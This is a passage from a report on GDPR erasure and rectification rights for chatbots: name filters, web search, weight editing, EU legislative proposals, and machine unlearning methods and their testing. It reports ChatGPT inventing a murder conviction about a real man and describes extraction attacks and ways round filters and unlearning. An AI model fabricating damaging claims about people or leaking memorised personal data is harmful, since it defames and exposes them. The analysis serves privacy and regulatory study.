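noyb goes further and maintains that a system which cannot produce accurate results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". Taken literally, this would prohibit any current chatbot from answering questions about people. The GDPR requires reasonable steps, which is a lower standard. A warning may be one of them before anyone has reported an error. Once a man reports that a chatbot calls him a murderer, the company knows exactly which statement is false, and it can reasonably do more than repeat the warning.

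### Blocking names and filtering replies

To block a name, a developer adds it to a list. Software compares each question or reply with the list and stops the reply if it finds a match. This is quick and cheap because the developer doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI also has a form people can use to ask it to remove their personal data. In *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, The Decoder expected the form to limit the damage but not solve the problem.

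A name is a poor way to identify a person. Blocking "Anna Keller" affects everyone with that name, including those who want people to find them. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

A block can also miss statements about the person it is meant to protect. A filter for "Łukasz Olejnik" has to match "Lukasz Olejnik", misspellings and spellings in other alphabets. If someone asks who owned the café that failed in a particular village, the chatbot can describe Anna Keller's debts without using her name.

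A more precise filter uses a second model to read each reply and block only a particular claim about a particular person. ChatGPT could then still give the rest of Schrems's biography. But the filter has to recognise the claim in any wording and language. For Holmen, it would need to block "he served the maximum sentence after a family tragedy" as well as "he killed two of his sons". If it is too broad, it will also block accurate reports about his complaint. If ChatGPT would otherwise call him a murderer in 1,000 replies and the filter misses 2% of them, 20 will still reach users.

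People can also run downloaded copies of an open-weight model without the filters. Filtering also requires the developer to keep a list of the people and claims it is suppressing. That list is itself personal data and, in a case like Holmen's, would be very damaging if it leaked.

### Web search

Web search can correct a false answer without changing the model. The software finds current pages and adds them to the model's prompt, so the reply can draw on them as well as on the weights. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and according to noyb it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer.

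noyb objects that the incorrect data may still be in the model. It also points out that OpenAI by default uses conversations for further training. The false story could therefore enter a later training set through the conversation in which ChatGPT invented it. A statement that began without any source would then have one.

Search works best for people with reliable pages about them, such as politicians and well-known researchers. For a private person, it may find nothing, and the model may then guess. The search may also return a namesake's criminal record or a false accusation on a blog. Many of the pages now online about Holmen are news reports that repeat the false story to explain that it is false, so the model has to summarise them correctly. Search also gives no protection if a user switches it off or a business runs the model without it.

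### Editing the weights

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it answers a particular question differently. ROME (rank-one model editing), a well-known method from 2022, treats part of the network as a memory. At one layer, a list of numbers k represents the subject, "Anna Keller". The layer multiplies k by a table of weights W, and the result, Wk, influences what the model says about her.

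The editor first calculates a result v* that would make the model answer "1984". It then changes the table so that k leads to v*. In its simplest form, the edit is:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new table by k gives exactly v*. For any other input q, the layer's output changes by:

(v* − Wk) × (kᵀq / kᵀk)

The fraction on the right depends on how closely q resembles k. For another woman called Anna Keller, it might be 0.9, so 90% of the change would also apply to her and the model might state her birth year incorrectly. If a user instead refers to the first Anna Keller as "the former owner of the café", the fraction might be 0.05, so the edit would have almost no effect and the model could give the old answer.

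ROME uses a more elaborate formula that disturbs typical other inputs as little as possible, but it cannot protect every input that resembles k. Other layers also affect the model's output, so after an edit changes Anna Keller's birth year to 1984, the model might still generate the sentence "Anna Keller turned 40 in 2019", which implies she was born in 1979. Each further edit changes weights that earlier edits and unrelated facts depend on, so errors can accumulate if a developer handles thousands of requests this way.

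An edit also needs a correct answer to replace the false one. A birth date is easy to correct, but no true fact can take the place of Holmen's invented murder conviction. He might want the model to respond that it has no information about him. The fine-tuning that noyb requested could achieve this with training examples in which the model declines to answer. Fine-tuning usually adjusts many more weights than a single edit, which makes its side effects harder to predict. Both methods aim to change answers, whereas machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of training data.

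### Does blocking count as erasure?

The GDPR lists restriction and erasure as different operations. Restriction means marking stored data to limit their future use. A filter that leaves memorised data in the weights but stops the chatbot from disclosing them is much closer to restriction than to erasure. Article 18 allows a person whose data a company has processed unlawfully to choose restriction instead of erasure, but it does not give the company that choice.

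noyb makes a similar point when it argues that the GDPR applies to data inside a company's systems just as it does to data the company shares. If the weights contain Anna Keller's real address, a fault in the filter or a new way of asking could still bring it out. Blocking may be an acceptable substitute when retraining would be disproportionate, as the French authority proposes, but this means excusing the company from erasure, not treating the data as erased.

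When a model invents a false birth date each time instead of retaining one, the weights may contain nothing that a developer could erase. Blocking the invented date then removes the inaccurate data at the only point where they exist. But blocking does not fulfil a request for rectification. Olejnik asked for accurate information about his paper, and OpenAI offered to block the output instead.

Before relying on a block, a developer should test whether the model's output about a person is invented or comes from data the model has retained. The test can be inconclusive, particularly when a reply mixes real and invented details, as the one about Holmen did. In that case, it is safer to treat the block as temporary protection while investigating further.

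### The comparison with search engines

Developers can point out that European law already accepts a remedy that leaves the source in place. Google Spain, the 2014 ruling behind the right to erasure, concerned two old newspaper notices about the forced sale of a man's property over debts. The court held that Google could be required to remove links to the notices from results for his name, even if the newspaper could lawfully keep the pages online. This remedy, called delisting, still lets the search engine show the pages for other searches.

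Delisting resembles blocking a name in a chatbot, but the two differ in ways that matter for the people affected:

| | Delisting | Blocking a name in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What disappears | Chosen links from searches for the name | Every reply that contains the name |
| What remains | The original page, and its entry in the search index | The model's weights |
| Who controls the source | Usually an independent publisher | The model's developer, or whoever holds a copy |
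| Effect on namesakes | Links about them stay in the results | The chatbot cannot mention them either |
| Checking the source | Anyone with the link can read the page | Users cannot read a fact in the weights |

The comparison partly supports developers, because the Court did not require Google to delete everything it held about the page. Making information harder to find can therefore be an adequate remedy. But the newspaper had its own right to publish the notices, and readers could still have a legitimate interest in them. An invented murder conviction in a model's weights has no independent publisher, and nobody has a comparable interest in keeping it there.

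In a 2022 ruling on Google, the Court decided that people who want a link delisted because the page is false must provide evidence that a significant part of it is manifestly inaccurate, but do not first need to win a case against the publisher. Under a similar rule for chatbots, Schrems could simply show his passport. Holmen would have to prove that something never happened, even though OpenAI could not point to any article or judgment supporting the claim. Requiring the company to name a source or stop making the claim would be fairer than asking the person to disprove every fabrication.

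### The Commission's proposal on sensitive data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make blocking an accepted alternative to removal for some special category data. The changes are not law.

A new Article 9(2)(k) would add an exception for developing and operating AI. The conditions are in a new Article 9(5), which Council of European Dentists' *Digital Omnibus on GDPR* reproduces:

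1. The controller must take measures to avoid collecting and processing special category data.
2. If it nevertheless identifies such data in its datasets or in the model, it must remove them.
3. If removal requires disproportionate effort, it must protect the data without undue delay, so that they are not used to produce outputs or disclosed to others.

The explanatory text gives re-engineering a model as an example of disproportionate effort. The exception would not cover a developer that needs special category data for its purpose, such as one training a diagnostic model on patient records.

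Suppose a general-purpose chatbot discloses Anna Keller's cancer diagnosis, which it memorised from a forum. Under the draft, the developer would have to delete the forum post from its dataset. If removing the diagnosis from the weights would mean retraining the model, the developer could use a filter instead. The dentists' organisation objects that companies could always call retraining an unreasonable burden, and that companies cannot guarantee that information spread across the weights does not affect an output.

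The proposal would not help the three complainants much. Schrems's date of birth and Olejnik's publications are ordinary personal data, while a criminal conviction falls under Article 10 of the GDPR. The accuracy principle and Article 16 would still apply to their cases.

### The joint opinion of February 2026

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, generally welcomed the aim of the exception. In EDPB and EDPS's *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), they accept that developers cannot always avoid collecting some sensitive data, particularly for general-purpose models. But they want a narrower text:

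- The article itself should limit the exception to "incidental and residual" processing. The Commission put this idea only in the explanatory text.
- The exception should not cover sensitive data that users type into prompts.
- A controller should be able to keep the data only if deletion is impossible or disproportionate. It should document its efforts, taking account of current technology and the effects on people.
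- Safeguards should apply throughout the development of the AI, and should prevent the controller from reusing the data for other purposes.

The requirement to document efforts would address a weakness in the draft. The duty to remove data begins when the controller "identifies" them, so a company that never tests its model for health data might never have to remove any. The duty to avoid such data in the first place limits this risk, but a record of the tests would help an authority find out whether the company looked for such data.

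The EDPB and the EDPS also support an unconditional right to object to the use of personal data for AI, which the Commission proposed separately. They recommend telling people about this right well before the processing starts, since removing their data from a model afterwards may be technically difficult.

### The Council's position and its critics

The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position would keep the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. It also includes safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations between the institutions still have to wait for the European Parliament, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until the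 institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, the current GDPR applies in full.

noyb's criticism of the Council concerns a different clause, on legitimate interest. noyb calls it a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including decades-old data about people who were never a company's customers. That overstates the change if, as Rudl reports, the existing legal basis and a right to object remain. noyb also counts Germany among the supporters of the Council's text, whereas Rudl reports that Germany voted against it.

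noyb's objection to the safeguards is more convincing. As it describes the text, the Council refers to the right to object that already exists in Article 21, which applies only in specific cases. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right. For someone whose data a developer cannot easily remove later, that difference could decide whether the data enter the model at all.

EDRi criticises the exception for sensitive data. Its *Beyond Simplification* argues that the proposal would change the legal test from whether a company may process such data in the first place to whether removing them is feasible. EDRi expects this to make retention normal and to weaken the rights to erasure and objection. It also sees a risk in the AI Act's rules on correcting bias, because companies could claim that they need sensitive data to test their models for discrimination and then claim that they cannot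 remove the data.

A strict prohibition has not kept health data out of models trained on the web, so a duty to remove or protect that data could improve on current practice. But EDRi is right that "disproportionate effort" has no clear benchmark. An authority would have to judge a company's claim that removal is too difficult, and its judgment could change with each new removal technique. The joint opinion's reference to current technology would at least require the company to keep its claim up to date.

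## What machine unlearning is and how it works

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Some methods guarantee this by retraining all or part of the model, which is usually too expensive for a large language model. Most methods for language models instead adjust the trained model's weights to make it less likely to reproduce the data, without guaranteeing that the data's influence is gone.

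### Exact and approximate unlearning

Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and the remaining training data the retain set. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) therefore define exact unlearning in terms of probabilities. Unlearning is exact if it is as likely to produce any given model as training on the retain set alone.

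Approximate unlearning changes an existing model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Some of these methods guarantee a mathematical limit on the remaining difference, but most do not.

Deleting text from the dataset and filtering replies are different measures, as the case of an address that a chatbot has memorised shows:

| Measure | What it changes | What happens to the memorised address |
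|---|---|---|
| Deleting the text from the dataset | The data for future training | The current model can still produce it |
| Output filter | The replies that reach users | It stays in the weights, and anyone who runs them without the filter may obtain it |
| Approximate unlearning | The weights | The model is less likely to produce it, but traces may remain |
| Exact unlearning | The weights, through full or partial retraining | The deleted text no longer has any influence, though the model could still guess the address or have learned it from another text |

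### Retraining from scratch

The simplest exact method is to retrain the model from scratch on the retain set. The forget set cannot have influenced the new model, so researchers judge faster methods by comparing them with retraining. Retraining is practical in experiments with small models or small forget sets.

Retraining removes only what the developer has found, so a missed copy or translation can still influence the new model.

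Retraining also does not produce a single correct model. One run might give her address a probability of 2% and another 5%, only because the data came in a different order. Shrishak therefore doubts that approximate methods should be judged by whether the models they produce are indistinguishable from a retrained one.

### SISA training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA training to reduce the amount of retraining. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

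1. **Sharded.** The developer divides the training data at random into equal parts, for example 20 shards. Each record goes into only one shard.
2. **Isolated.** The developer trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no information.
3. **Sliced.** The developer divides each shard further, for example into 50 slices. Training starts with the first slice and adds the others one at a time. The developer saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice.
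4. **Aggregated.** To classify a new photograph, all 20 models make a prediction, and the software takes a majority vote or averages their probabilities.

Suppose Anna Keller's record is in slice 30 of shard 7. The other 19 models were not trained on it. The developer deletes the record, loads the copy of model 7 saved before slice 30, and retrains from there. This is exact unlearning, because the record did not influence anything the developer keeps.

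Slicing saves less time than sharding. The later stages of training use the most data, so a developer who restarts in the middle still has most of the work to do. For a single deletion at a random position, slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average.

Sharding helps less as deletions accumulate. If a developer with S shards collects K random deletions and handles them together, a given shard escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)ᴷ. The expected share of shards to retrain is therefore:

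1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

With 20 shards, this gives:

| Deletions | Expected share of shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number images. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder task with photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions. The share of photographs whose correct category was among the system's five best guesses fell by more than 19 percentage points.

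Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. In another test, with ten shards, the researchers reduced the drop in accuracy to less than one point by starting every model from one already trained on public data. But SISA can't remove anything from that starting model, which is a serious gap if the public data came from the web and include personal data.

### Why developers do not train language models this way

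A developer has to choose SISA before training begins. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can convert an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B to SISA. They also consider such methods very expensive at the scale of generative AI.

Splitting the data would probably make a language model much weaker, since each of the 20 models would be trained on only a twentieth of the text. The software would also have to run all 20 models and combine their probabilities for every token of a reply.

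Repeated information is another problem. If 40 copies of the article about Anna Keller's debts are spread at random over 20 shards, they will be in about 17 of them on average. With 400 copies, practically every shard will contain one, and her request alone would require almost complete retraining. The developer could put all the copies in the same shard, but only if it recognised them before training.

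Exact unlearning is more practical for some other systems. Shrishak gives the examples of decision trees and recommender systems that compare a user with similar users. Suitable versions of these can remove a record without retraining the whole system.

### Certified removal

Certified removal permits a small difference from retraining but sets a limit on it. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) defined it in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Let A be the training method, D the training data, x the record to remove and M the removal method. M achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models:

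P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) + δ

P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) + δ

Here D∖x means the data without the record. Any result is almost equally likely whether the developer removed the record after training or never used it. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, a result with a 20% probability when the record was never used has at most about a 22% probability when the record was removed. If both numbers are zero, the unlearning is exact.

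A removal method can fail even if the new weights are close to those of a retrained model. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model in which one weight is zero unless a particular record was in the training data. If a removal method reduces this weight from 5 to 0.001, anyone who sees the weights can still tell that the record was there.

Their own method for linear models therefore has two parts. It estimates the best weights without the record in a single step:

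w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

The original weights are w*, Δ measures how strongly the record influenced them, and H describes how the loss on the remaining data curves around them. The developer adds random noise to the loss during the original training to hide the small error that this step leaves. The largest possible error grows with each removal, which weakens the guarantee.

Guo and colleagues proved the guarantee for regularised linear models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, and with regularisation it has a single lowest point, so the method can estimate where that point would move if the record were removed. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) also covers a family of models that includes logistic regression.

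A neural network's loss has many valleys, so the same proof does not apply. The calculation would also be too large for a language model, because H has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 64 billion billion entries.

Earlier proofs for neural networks assumed conditions that many real networks do not meet, such as a smooth loss or a single best solution. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) removed these assumptions in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*. Their main method limits the overall size of the weights, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set alone. Each step limits the size of the update and adds random noise, which gradually hides whether the original model had seen the forget set.

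The noise required for this guarantee can make the model less useful. The simplest certified method adds it all at once. If the developer limits the vector of all the model's weights to a length of 100, then for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the typical noise added to each weight is about 970, which would destroy the model. Koloskova and colleagues add the noise in many small steps, with fine-tuning in between to repair some of the damage, and they report better results than earlier methods. But a proof that covers any neural network does not show that a language model with billions of weights would still be useful afterwards.

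Other researchers have adapted the single-step method to deep networks by approximating H, according to the review *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2026).

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record during training, before anyone has asked for erasure. Its definition resembles certified removal but involves no removal method. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record:

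P(A(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ T) + δ

To achieve this for a neural network, the training program calculates a separate update for each example and shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length. It then sums the updates, adds random noise and uses the result to change the weights. No example can change the sum by more than the fixed length, so the noise can hide its contribution.

Guo and colleagues note that a model trained with differential privacy already satisfies certified removal, even if the developer does nothing when an erasure request arrives. Bourtoule and colleagues do not accept this as unlearning, because the record in question still has some influence on the model. Removing that influence entirely would require setting ε, the parameter that limits each record's influence, to zero, and the model could then learn nothing from its data. The EDPB's test for anonymity is closer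 to Guo and colleagues' view, because it tolerates an insignificant likelihood of extraction.

Shrishak suggests a compromise. The developer deletes the data from its dataset after each request but keeps using the model. Once it has received enough requests, it retires the model and trains a new one, again with differential privacy.

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained entirely with differential privacy. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with a δ of about one in 9 billion. In their test, they gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, and it did not reproduce the next 50 tokens, exactly or nearly exactly, for any of them. The same test detected memorisation in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

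This protection made the model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size without differential privacy. Overall, it performed about as well as models from about five years earlier. According to Google Research's announcement, *VaultGemma*, differential privacy also makes training less stable and requires larger batches and more computing power.

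Differential privacy can also make a model less accurate about facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims in the articles it then wrote. For topics in AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 31.6% with differential privacy at ε = 8. The noise spreads probability over more tokens, so the model produces false statements in place of facts it has not learned. A developer that uses differential privacy to protect people's data may therefore find it harder to comply with the GDPR's accuracy principle.

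### One person in many records

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence, not to a person. If information about someone appears in k sequences, the limit on the ratio between the two probabilities rises from e^ε to e^(kε), and δ grows as well. For ε = 2:

| Sequences about the person | Limit on the ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 7 | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 485 million |

Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. A limit of 1.2 million offers hardly any protection, although it does not mean that the model has memorised the document. The guarantee is meaningless for an article that appears on 400 websites. To protect Anna Keller as a person, the developer would have to treat all the passages about her as a single record, which requires finding them all before training.

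Ramesh and colleagues found that a model trained with differential privacy learned a fact only after training on it several times. This suggests that the method protects someone mentioned once better than someone whose details appear on many pages.

Differential privacy is easier to apply to fine-tuning, where a company may know which records belong to which customer. Sinha (2026) presented a way to do this with Google's Gemma models in the talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to a model that completes programmers' code. Differentially private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, so anything the model memorised in its original training stays in the weights.

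### Gradient ascent

Most approximate methods for language models start with a finished model and a forget set. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. Let x be a prompt and y the reply to remove, such as Anna Keller's address. The developer increases the loss on that reply:

L_F(w) = −log p_w(y | x), with the update w ← w + η∇L_F(w)

Here p_w is the probability that a model with weights w gives the reply, and η sets the size of each step. The main weakness is that this loss has no upper limit. It keeps growing as the address becomes less likely, reaching 13.8 at a probability of one in a million, so the updates continue long after the model has practically stopped producing the address. Because these updates also change weights that the model needs for grammar and unrelated facts, the model may end up writing nonsense.

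A common variant, gradient difference, also trains the model on the retain set as usual, by minimising L_R − L_F, where L_R is the loss on the retain set. This helps preserve the model's other abilities, but each step uses only a small sample of the retain set and can damage whatever that sample doesn't cover.

### Preference-style losses

Developers often train chatbots to prefer one reply to another. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts this technique by treating the reply in the forget set as the rejected one. It minimises:

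L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + (p_w(y | x) / p₀(y | x))^β)

The original model's probability is p₀, and β controls how quickly the updates weaken. The loss approaches zero as the reply becomes less likely, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no lower limit. With β = 1, the first update is as strong as in gradient ascent. Once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the updates are only about 2% as strong.

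The model therefore deteriorates more slowly, but the loss does not specify what it should answer instead, so the probability taken from Anna Keller's address may go to another person's address. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) compared eleven methods in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* and found that NPO suppressed the forget set well but harmed performance on the retain set. A related method, direct preference optimisation, also gives the model a preferred reply, such as "I don't know". It preserved performance better, but its replies made it easier to tell which data the developer had targeted.

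### Changing internal representations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the numbers that a middle layer of the network computes while it processes a text. Let h_w(x) be these numbers for the current model and h₀(x) those for the original. RMU minimises:

‖h_w(x_F) − c·u‖² + α‖h_w(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

The first part pushes the numbers for a forget text x_F towards a random direction u, with strength c. The second part keeps the numbers for a retained text x_R close to their original values, and α sets the weight of this part. When the model processes the forget text, its later layers then receive meaningless input, so they cannot produce the right continuation.

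RMU usually changes only a few layers, so information elsewhere in the network may survive. The model's replies about the forget set can also be strange enough to show that someone has tampered with it. In Tiwary and colleagues' comparison, RMU suppressed the forget set but made it recognisable and harmed performance on other data.

Unlearning can damage a model increasingly fast as the developer removes more data, which Graßhoff and colleagues call catastrophic unlearning. They also warn that it may affect some groups of people more than others. A company that handles thousands of requests would therefore have to check the model's performance for different groups as well as its average performance.

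### The strongest methods of 2025 and 2026

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) reduced the side effects of gradient ascent with a method called K-FADE. It also raises the loss on the forget set, but adjusts each step according to how much it would change the model's replies to other prompts:

w′ = w + ηG⁻¹∇L_F(w)

The table G describes how sensitive the replies on the retain set are to changes in the weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, and gradient ascent would increase both by 1. If replies on the retain set are 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, K-FADE increases the first by only 0.01 and the second by 1. For a real model, G is far too large to calculate in full, so K-FADE uses an approximation that preserves some of the interactions between weights.

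On a benchmark about fictional authors, a single step gave the best combination at the time of forgetting and preserved performance. Further fine-tuning weakened the unlearning, but the developer could often restore much of it with little computation by applying the same change again. This would be useful for a company that keeps updating its model.

McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They designed K-FADE for developers who want to stop unwanted outputs while keeping the model useful, which they distinguish from cases where people withdraw their data. Someone with a right to erasure is entitled to it even if the model becomes less useful.

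Tiwary and colleagues' own method, from November 2026, can be added to any of the eleven methods they tested. It compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to an answer. If the original gives "Graz" a probability of 90% and the unlearned model 0.2%, the logarithms of those probabilities differ by about 6.1. A large difference suggests that the answer comes from the forget set. If an unlearning method leaves too small a difference, further training first widens it.

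When a user asks a question, the original model drafts a reply and the software measures this difference. If it is too large, the software rejects the draft and asks for another without the rejected words. On average, this improved both forgetting and performance on the retain set. But the company has to keep running the original weights, which still contain the data. The combined system is therefore closer to a sophisticated output filter than to erasure, and it could not protect anyone if the company published those weights.

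There is clearer evidence that deployed products use filters than that they use unlearning. Graßhoff and colleagues describe filters on prompts and replies as widely deployed, mainly against harmful content, and OpenAI has used them to block people's names. Google has also released VaultGemma, a small model trained with differential privacy.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" now covers two different goals: removal, which means that particular training data no longer influence the weights, and suppression, which means that the model or the system around it does not produce certain content. Achieving one does not ensure the other.

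Even if a developer removes a phone number from the training data and retrains the model, the model may still produce the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues give a real example with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It could draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the pictures included people's own photographs of the character.

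Users can also supply information that the developer has removed. If someone enters Anna Keller's age, job and address, a model may infer something about her health from what it has learned about similar people. Retraining without her data would not prevent this.

Suppression has the opposite weakness, because the data may stay in the weights. Both approaches can also affect content that nobody meant to remove.

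The right goal therefore depends on the complaint. If a woman objects that a developer used her data without a legal basis, stopping the chatbot from mentioning her does not undo that use. If a chatbot falsely accuses her of a crime, she mainly needs it to stop repeating the accusation. Bogen and colleagues recommend that regulators and courts judge whether a developer has made reasonable efforts, because they doubt the technology will work perfectly soon.

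One could reply that removal can count as erasure without preventing every matching output. Under the comparison in the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, a guess does not come from Anna Keller's data if the model would make it just as readily without them. She may still have a claim about the output, but the developer has erased what it held about her in the weights. Bogen and colleagues partly accept this argument, saying that such inferences may not matter if the complaint is only about the use of her data without consent.

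Newer methods bring the two goals closer together in some cases. McKinney and colleagues also distinguish between the goals, but show that the same kind of update can serve both when the developer knows exactly which data to remove. In their tests, K-FADE suppressed the forget set and made the model's outputs resemble those of a model trained without it. But the mathematical argument that the update approximates retraining holds only for simple linear models, and a real person's data are rarely as easy to identify as a benchmark's data about fictional authors.

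Koloskova and colleagues more strongly challenge the claim that guaranteed removal is largely confined to simpler models, because their proof covers neural networks in general. But their work has not yet made certified removal practical for large language models. The methods that work best on these models have mainly become better at suppression, so Bogen and colleagues' distinction still matters to anyone who asks for erasure.

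## Testing a model after unlearning

Tests on a finished model can prove that unlearning failed but not that it worked. In experiments since 2024, models that had stopped answering questions about forgotten people or books often answered them again after researchers compressed or fine-tuned the models. Unlearning can also expose the person it is meant to protect, because someone who compares the model before and after may be able to tell whose data the developer removed.

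### What each test can show

Suppose a developer has changed a chatbot's weights to remove Anna Keller's old debts, and an examiner receives only the finished model. Four kinds of test are common:

| Test | What the examiner does | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Asks about her debts in different ways | The model does not disclose them in reply to these questions | Other wordings, languages and longer conversations |
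| Extraction | Tries to make the model reproduce the newspaper article | These attempts did not work | Stronger or newer attacks |
| Membership inference | Estimates whether the article was in the training data | The model's probabilities for the article look like those for unused text | Whether the test could have detected the article in the first place |
| Comparison with a retrained model | Compares replies and probabilities with those of a model trained without the article | The two models behave alike on the inputs compared | Other inputs, and later changes to the model |

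A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. If the model gives the exact amount of a person's debts without web search, it has almost certainly retained the information. But a model can pass simply because it never learned the information in the first place. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) examined prominent benchmarks for models that process both images and text, and found that the models had never properly memorised the personal facts they were later supposed to forget. An examiner therefore also needs access to the original model, to check that it disclosed the debts before unlearning.

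Comparing the model with one retrained without the article is the most informative of the four tests, but a developer that had already retrained its model would not need unlearning. Researchers therefore make the comparison on a small scale. They fine-tune one copy of a model on a set of texts and another copy on the same set without the part to be forgotten. They then apply an unlearning method to the first copy and check how closely it resembles the second.

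Most of the results below come from such experiments. A commercial chatbot will usually have learned about Anna Keller in its original training, from copies of the article scattered among billions of pages. A method that works on facts recently added by fine-tuning may not work on what the chatbot learned about her.

### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose the examiner asks 3,000 questions and the model never mentions the debts. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen question leads to a leak. The chance that 3,000 independent questions all produce clean answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

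(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If the true leak rate were above 0.1%, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no leaks. But a rate of 0.1% would still produce about 10,000 leaks in ten million similar queries, and the result is consistent with either that many leaks or none. To lower the bound to one expected leak in ten million queries, the examiner would need about 30 million answers without a leak.

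The bound holds only for questions drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose 1% of users paste the opening lines of the article into the chatbot, and the model continues with the debts 20% of the time. Ten million queries would then produce 20,000 leaks, twice the supposed maximum, yet a test of direct questions might find none. The bound also does not apply to someone who searches for a prompt that works and then repeats it.

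The questions must also be independent. If the examiner writes ten questions and uses software to reword each of them 300 times, the 3,000 answers may be worth little more than ten, and ten answers without a leak only put an upper limit of about 26% on the leak rate. Even with 3,000 independent questions, the limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% if the examiner's software misses half of all leaks. The result applies only to the version tested, so any later change to the weights requires a new test.

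### TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors

Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped later research on unlearning in language models. One of them, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from the benchmark. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all the answers, then tried to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, using four methods, including gradient ascent.

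To measure forgetting, they calculated a truth ratio for each question:

R = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

The test adjusts the probabilities for answer length. It rewords the correct answer because a model may no longer produce the memorised sentence but still give the fact a higher probability than wrong answers. If the model gives "historical fiction" a probability of 0.6 as an author's genre and wrong genres an average of 0.15, the ratio of wrong to correct is 0.25. For an author who was not in the training data, the ratio would probably be closer to 1.

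A statistical test then compared the ratios from the unlearned model with those from a model trained without the forgotten authors. None of the four methods passed when two authors were removed, because the ratios still differed clearly. When more authors were removed, some methods brought the model closer to the retrained one but made it unusable, and it sometimes wrote gibberish.

Passing this test means only that it found no significant difference. The smallest task covers two authors and has 40 questions, so the test detects a difference only if the two distributions of ratios are about 30 percentage points apart at some point. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of about 10 points is enough. A method can therefore pass the smallest task while the model still differs noticeably from a retrained one.

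Soon afterwards, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a score of 0.99 out of 1 for removing two authors, although its method removes nothing from the original model. It trains a second model to remember the forget set and subtracts that model's predictions from the original's. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that such methods leave the original weights intact, so anyone who has them can recover the information immediately.

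### MUSE and the cost of forgetting

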